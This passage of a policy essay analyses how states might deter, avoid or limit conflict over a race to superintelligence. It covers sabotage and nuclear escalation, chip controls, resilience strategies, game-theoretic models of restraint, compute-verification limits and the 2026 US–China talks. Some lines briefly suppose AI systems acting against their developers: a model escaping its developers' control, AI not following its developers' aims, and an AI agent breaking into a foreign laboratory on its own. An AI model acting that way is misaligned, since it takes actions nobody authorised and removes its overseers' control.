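Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat bombing as a last resort because they expect milder sabotage to be enough. The objection that matters most for nuclear war is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that it may not be. A leading project may have far better security than today's AI companies, perhaps with large numbers of AIs finding and fixing flaws in its software. Guards and better surveillance could keep out human saboteurs. Rivals could then threaten the project only with missiles, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a powerful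 system there.

If the protection stops just one nuclear-armed rival from sabotaging the project, that rival loses its safer options, even if others keep theirs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been fairly rare even in wars involving leading cyber powers, so some states may already be unable to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to agreeing when they suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

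Better protection could push the attacker further, to nuclear weapons, which have their clearest military advantage against a buried site. MAIM would then depend on a nuclear threat. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks ends with tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thinks China would be far less likely to use these than cyberattacks. But he also considers whether the United States could simply continue in hardened sites, and one counterargument he records is that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could still set its AI back by years.

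This is a good reason for MAIM's advice against hardening, but states will find the advice hard to follow. A company that leaves its project open to Chinese sabotage also leaves it open to criminals and terrorists, and the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose also includes keeping dangerous AI from such groups. Governments may also harden their sites for reasons unrelated to MAIM, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do. Hendrycks and Khoja had counted on large, hot data centres being difficult to put underground.

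Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether governments should reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves most attention if strong evidence shows that a catastrophe or a decisive strategic advantage is close. However, every important government would have to understand and believe the threat beforehand, and they cite a warning from nuclear history that someone always misses the message.

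Inspections could make strong security less dangerous, because a rival that can check what happens inside a well-guarded site has less reason to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Mazarr would start with promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems more resilient instead of trying to slow progress.

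## Limits, reassurance and defence as alternatives to attack

A trailing state that decides against sabotage and bombing can still withhold chips from its rival, copy the rival's technology, or prepare to live with a rival that has superintelligence. The leading state can do much to make an attack less tempting, and the two states can agree on limits. All of these options have serious weaknesses, but a government can try them without starting a war.

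### Withholding chips

Frontier AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, so a country that cannot buy them has to make its own or train smaller models. The United States, which currently leads in AI, uses export controls to limit China's access to these chips. The controls are slowing a country that is behind, but they would already be in place if China pulled ahead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 is the best American AI chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Stan had already reported in September that the licensed chips were not selling (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

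Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. In mid-November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

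The main weakness of chip controls is that they give the target a strong reason to find substitutes. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, but he has an interest in saying so. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to DeepSeek's competitive models as a sign that the controls have significant limits. Those models show that the controls did not keep China away from the frontier, but without the controls China might have caught up by now.

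There is little sign so far that denial provokes violence. The United States issued the November rule days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. The two leaders also agreed to keep their trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Beijing seems to treat chip controls as part of ordinary rivalry, but Chinese leaders apparently do not yet believe the race will decide their country's survival. If they came to believe it, they might see the same controls as an attempt to make China's inferiority permanent.

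China can use similar methods. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. In September 2026 the US government was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such restrictions put pressure on the whole American economy, but they would hardly stop a project that already had its chips.

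### Copying the leader

A trailing state that expects to copy its rival's superintelligence has less reason to bomb the project. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using it. An attack would then interrupt research that China hoped to steal. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

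Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that Chinese groups were already copying advanced American models on an "industrial" scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). This accusation of theft comes from a rival, but it fits what Mueller would expect from a fast follower.

Copying works best when progress is slow. During an intelligence explosion, a stolen model might be out of date within weeks. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Chip controls therefore make theft less useful, which protects the American lead but also takes away one of China's reasons not to attack. Theft also does not help a government that fears losing control of AI.

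### Preparing to ride it out

In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs the blow and retaliates afterwards, instead of launching its missiles at the first warning. A government that can do this does not have to decide within minutes whether to launch. Frelinger and Mueller adapt this Cold War idea in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race goes and to leave later decision-makers as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

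These preparations were proposed for the United States, but a trailing state might benefit more from them. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the trailing state attacked because it expected only a fifth of the disputed good once its rival had superintelligence. If its own preparations raised that share to just over a third, it would prefer to wait. This would partly solve the commitment problem, because the trailing state could prepare alone, without trusting any promise from the leading state.

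Some of the defensive work is fairly clear, such as replacing weak encryption, separating command networks from the internet, and keeping power and water running after a cyberattack. A RAND paper on resilience says individuals, companies, and local and state governments can all contribute, and compares this to civil defence and to preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001.

The biggest problem with defence is that nobody knows what weapons a superintelligence would invent. A government can prepare for better versions of known attacks, but it may have only weeks to respond to something new. Preparation also takes years and does little for a country's interests abroad. Some of it could also alarm the leading state. For example, a trailing state that spreads out its missile launchers to protect them may look as if it is getting ready to fire.

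### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller takes the leading state's side of the problem and sorts its options into three strategies: protection, threatened retaliation, and reassurance or reward.

**Protection**, such as air defences, concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity, makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leading state has to pay for all of this in advance, and the measures may slow its AI work. Protecting only some sites may achieve little, because the attacker can choose the weakest one. It is also hard to deter an attack this way when the attacker would lose little by trying. If the attacker would gain 100 from stopping the project and lose 1 by launching a cyberattack, the cyberattack is worth trying at any chance of success above 1%. If it would lose 50 by launching an air raid, the raid needs a chance above 50%.

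Mueller also includes strikes on the rival's weapons before it can use them. He warns that such strikes could set off a major war.

**Threatened retaliation** may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for a powerful military. But a threat to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough. Mueller compares the attacker to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for a queen, since a state losing the race might accept damage to its second-best project if it could wreck the best one. The leading state would have to threaten something its rival valued more, and the rival would have to believe the threat.

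American nuclear weapons probably discourage an attack large enough to cripple the whole American AI industry, but they are much less useful against a small or ambiguous one. A clear red line makes retaliation more believable, but it also shows the attacker how far it can safely go. An attacker that expects to go unidentified may ignore the threat.

**Reassurance and reward** make peace more attractive. The leading state could allow joint projects between American and Chinese companies, reveal more about its work, or even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. Mueller suggests that a group of American allies developing AI together might reassure Beijing a little, even if the group excluded China, as long as the allies seemed likely to restrain Washington.

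Reassurance is slow because a country's reputation changes slowly and other governments judge it more by its actions than its words. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue over time and stop when the recipient misbehaves. A one-off reward for not attacking gives the rival no reason to hold back later. He expects the United States to have more success reassuring other countries than reassuring China, at least in the near term.

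### Where protection and reassurance conflict

A government cannot get the full benefit of all three strategies at once. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility, but it also improves the rival's ability to attack. Forces that can retaliate can also strike first, so building them may frighten the country they are meant to deter.

The sharpest conflict concerns hardened data centres. Supporters of MAIM want states to leave their AI projects exposed, because a project that nobody can disrupt looks like a bid for dominance. Mueller replies, in effect, that most protective measures give a state little offensive power, so they should not frighten anyone much. Both points are reasonable, because hardening a data centre cannot hurt anyone but may remove a rival's last chance to stop the project inside. How threatening it looks depends on what the rival thinks is in the building. A leading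 state could reduce the problem by hardening its sites early, while they hold only commercial chatbots, or by letting inspectors into them later.

Some measures avoid the conflict. Mueller calls the ability to trace a cyberattack to its source "unequivocally desirable", because it makes retaliation more credible and reduces the risk of blaming the wrong country. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. This requires no sacrifice from the state, but he admits that AI companies get more attention than the government and have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

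The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. BIS, for example, described its November rule on chips and servers as protecting "American Super Intelligence Technology". Chinese specialists will know that the term is being used this broadly, but the habit makes it harder for either government to use the word for a real threshold in AI capability.

### Mazarr's programme

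In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". He assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or a model that escapes its developers' control. Bombing the other country's data centres would solve few of these problems.

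The programme has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities against others.
- **Intelligence.** Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress and about accidents and misuse. Mazarr expects this to become more important than spying on armies.
- **Keeping up.** The United States keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
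- **Resilience.** It disperses and defends its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society for attacks and breakdowns. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

Mazarr does not expect promises alone to achieve much, because the two governments trust each other too little. He sees promises as a starting point for other confidence-building measures. Resilience would make an attack less rewarding and leave the victim strong enough to retaliate.

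The weakest part of Mazarr's programme is keeping up with the rival. If both countries are determined never to fall behind, each will see the other racing, and neither can be sure that it is level. The programme also depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act differently if a single threshold forced them to consider strategic defeat, and recent forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 make such a threshold harder to dismiss. If he is wrong about the pace, resilience would still be worth having, but the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep.

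### When mutual restraint is rational

Two countries might both prefer a careful race to a reckless one and still end up in a reckless one. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens. In their model, each country chooses between developing AGI carefully and developing it faster but less safely. Both options involve developing AGI, so "restraint" here only means taking more care.

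The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both speed up or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both countries lose *c* for the added danger of a catastrophe.

When both are careful, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that speeds up alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that it gains by speeding up only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

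*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

As an invented example, suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a reckless one. The right-hand side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what happens when the loss from the added danger is 10 or 30.

| What the countries do | Added danger costs 10 | Added danger costs 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
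| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One speeds up | 74 for the faster, 26 for the other | 54 for the faster, 6 for the other |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone will not fix it. At a cost of 30, neither country wants to speed up first. But if one expects the other to speed up, it will too, because it would get 30 instead of 6.

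If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300 for each country, or three times the value of winning, then a cost of 30 means that speeding up adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The dividing line of 24 corresponds to 8 points.

Being careful is also the better choice only if a country is confident enough that its rival is being careful too. With a cost of 30, it must be at least 80% sure (in general, the dividing line over the cost, here 24/30). Sharing the benefits reduces the confidence needed. If the second country would receive 60 instead of 20, the dividing line falls to 12 and the necessary confidence to 40%. Verification also helps, by making each country more confident in the other.

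Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. The countries can then punish cheating. If one speeds up, both do so from then on. In the case where the added danger reduces the payoff by only 10, suppose that in each round without AGI a country gets 5 if both are careful, 3 if both speed up, and 6 if it speeds up alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, lasting restraint is worth 105 and cheating about 82. If the chance is 50%, restraint is worth 65 and cheating 66.5, so the agreement breaks down.

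Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI is some way off, because there is still time to punish anyone who cheats. The invented earnings also assume that, until AGI arrives, racing carefully earns more than racing recklessly. But AI companies may earn more by releasing models faster, in which case the prospect of future rounds would not help sustain restraint.

Root is more pessimistic. In his model, rational players sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, and "wonder weapons" and repeated play make the situation worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he adds growing shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not follow its developers' aims. Shared danger is therefore central to making restraint rational in both models.

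The earlier paper *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, is more optimistic. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather cooperate if it could be sure the other would. This matches the right-hand column of the table. Whether the real race belongs there depends on how large governments think the danger is, and they may disagree. If Washington puts the danger at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington speeds up whatever Beijing does, and Beijing has to follow. Abraham and colleagues' basic model leaves this case out because it assumes both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks.

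### What inspectors could see

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher propose a joint "off switch". Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict or halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They could start building before they agreed whether a halt was necessary, which makes the idea easier to accept than an immediate ban.

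The institute's draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

A rough calculation shows why the second limit is so low. An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. Sixteen would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but 1,600 would need only 18 days. Those 1,600 chips would draw about 2 megawatts, a tenth of a traditional data centre's supply, and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. A satellite probably wouldn't spot them, so inspectors would have to keep track of individual chips. However, a cheat with 1,600 chips would need about a year to match GPT-4's training. It would still be far from superintelligence unless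 it also had much better algorithms.

| What an agreement limits | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production of advanced chips | Visits to the few factories that make them | Chips stockpiled earlier |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips and the links between them | Work on unregistered chips |
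| Research on better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Most of it |
| Copies of finished models | Very little | A copy on a few portable drives |

The fourth row is the most troublesome. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given model each year, then after three years a fixed limit on computing would allow models that would have needed eight times that limit at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research itself, which is harder to monitor and much less popular with scientists.

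An agreement would not remove the threat of force. The draft treaty allows states to act against a country that goes ahead with a superintelligence project anyway, so it would limit force to clearer and rarer cases. That is an improvement if inspections show who is cheating, but less of one if the United States or China refuses to join.

### The arms control dead zone and the AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think most arms control suits AI badly. They look at how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how widely a country uses it. Inspectors can tell a warship from a ferry. Nuclear power plants are harder to distinguish from parts of a weapons programme, but they form a small, separate industry, so inspecting one reveals little about the rest of the country's armed forces. The same AI model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and companies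 and armies use AI everywhere, so an inspector who saw enough to detect cheating would also see industrial and military secrets. They call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and widespread adoption the "dead zone", and conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work.

This objection is strongest against rules on how governments use AI. A limit on training runs is easier to check, because inspectors need to know only how much computing a site does, not its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe also say AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. That is doubtful for frontier AI, since very few factories can make the best chips. But a data centre may well do secret government work, and its owner will not welcome foreign inspectors, even if they promise to ignore that work.

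One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and make their decisions explainable to people. Countries that wanted to buy advanced military AI would have to accept the same rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports when the buying country does not meet their conditions.

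A government's choices can make the military uses of a technology easier to tell from its other uses, as happened with rockets. American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space launchers looked much alike in the early 1960s. Later, both countries put their missiles in remote underground silos to survive an attack and kept their space launchers above ground, which had the unintended effect of helping inspectors tell them apart.

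Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can insist that suppliers follow the rules. Companies also dislike being left out of a regulated market. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The proposal acknowledges in a note that a cartel can survive only if cheating brings a small or brief advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. Under those conditions, a trailing state already has little reason to attack. The cartel would also label the wrong systems for a superintelligence crisis, because the system a trailing state fears most may be a private company's research model with no military label. The cartel might still reduce lesser misunderstandings, for instance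 by showing that a particular data centre does no military work.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The meetings produced some useful written commitments to talk, but no written limits on AI.

At the Beijing summit in May, both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but they meant different things by the term. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that Washington publicised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Stan reported that the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing on them.

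*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by late September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "SI" where the Chinese one says "AI". China's Foreign Ministry added that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News.

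If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory on its own, Washington could use the incident channel to say that it had not ordered the intrusion, before Beijing decided it was under attack. But a channel helps only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

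The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 is harder to assess, because much of what the public knows comes from remarks made afterwards. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

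In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House recorded in its written account. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but neither government has published wording that shows what counts as a major operation or as human involvement.

| Subject | Position on December 5, 2026 |
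| --- | --- |
| Regular AI dialogue | In both governments' written statements |
| Channel for AI incidents | In both governments' written statements |
| Military crisis communications | China's written statement says the two will sign a memorandum |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, without details |
| Limits on training, inspections or a promise not to attack data centres | No agreement announced |

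The measures in the last row would do most to prevent a war over superintelligence. Mazarr's programme begins with a promise not to attack, but no state has publicly made one. Trump and Xi also met Russia's President Putin in Shenzhen, but the three produced only general language on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

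Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could give rivals some of the confidence that the game models show they need. But the compact is only a proposal, and it would need support from President Trump, who rejects global regulation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
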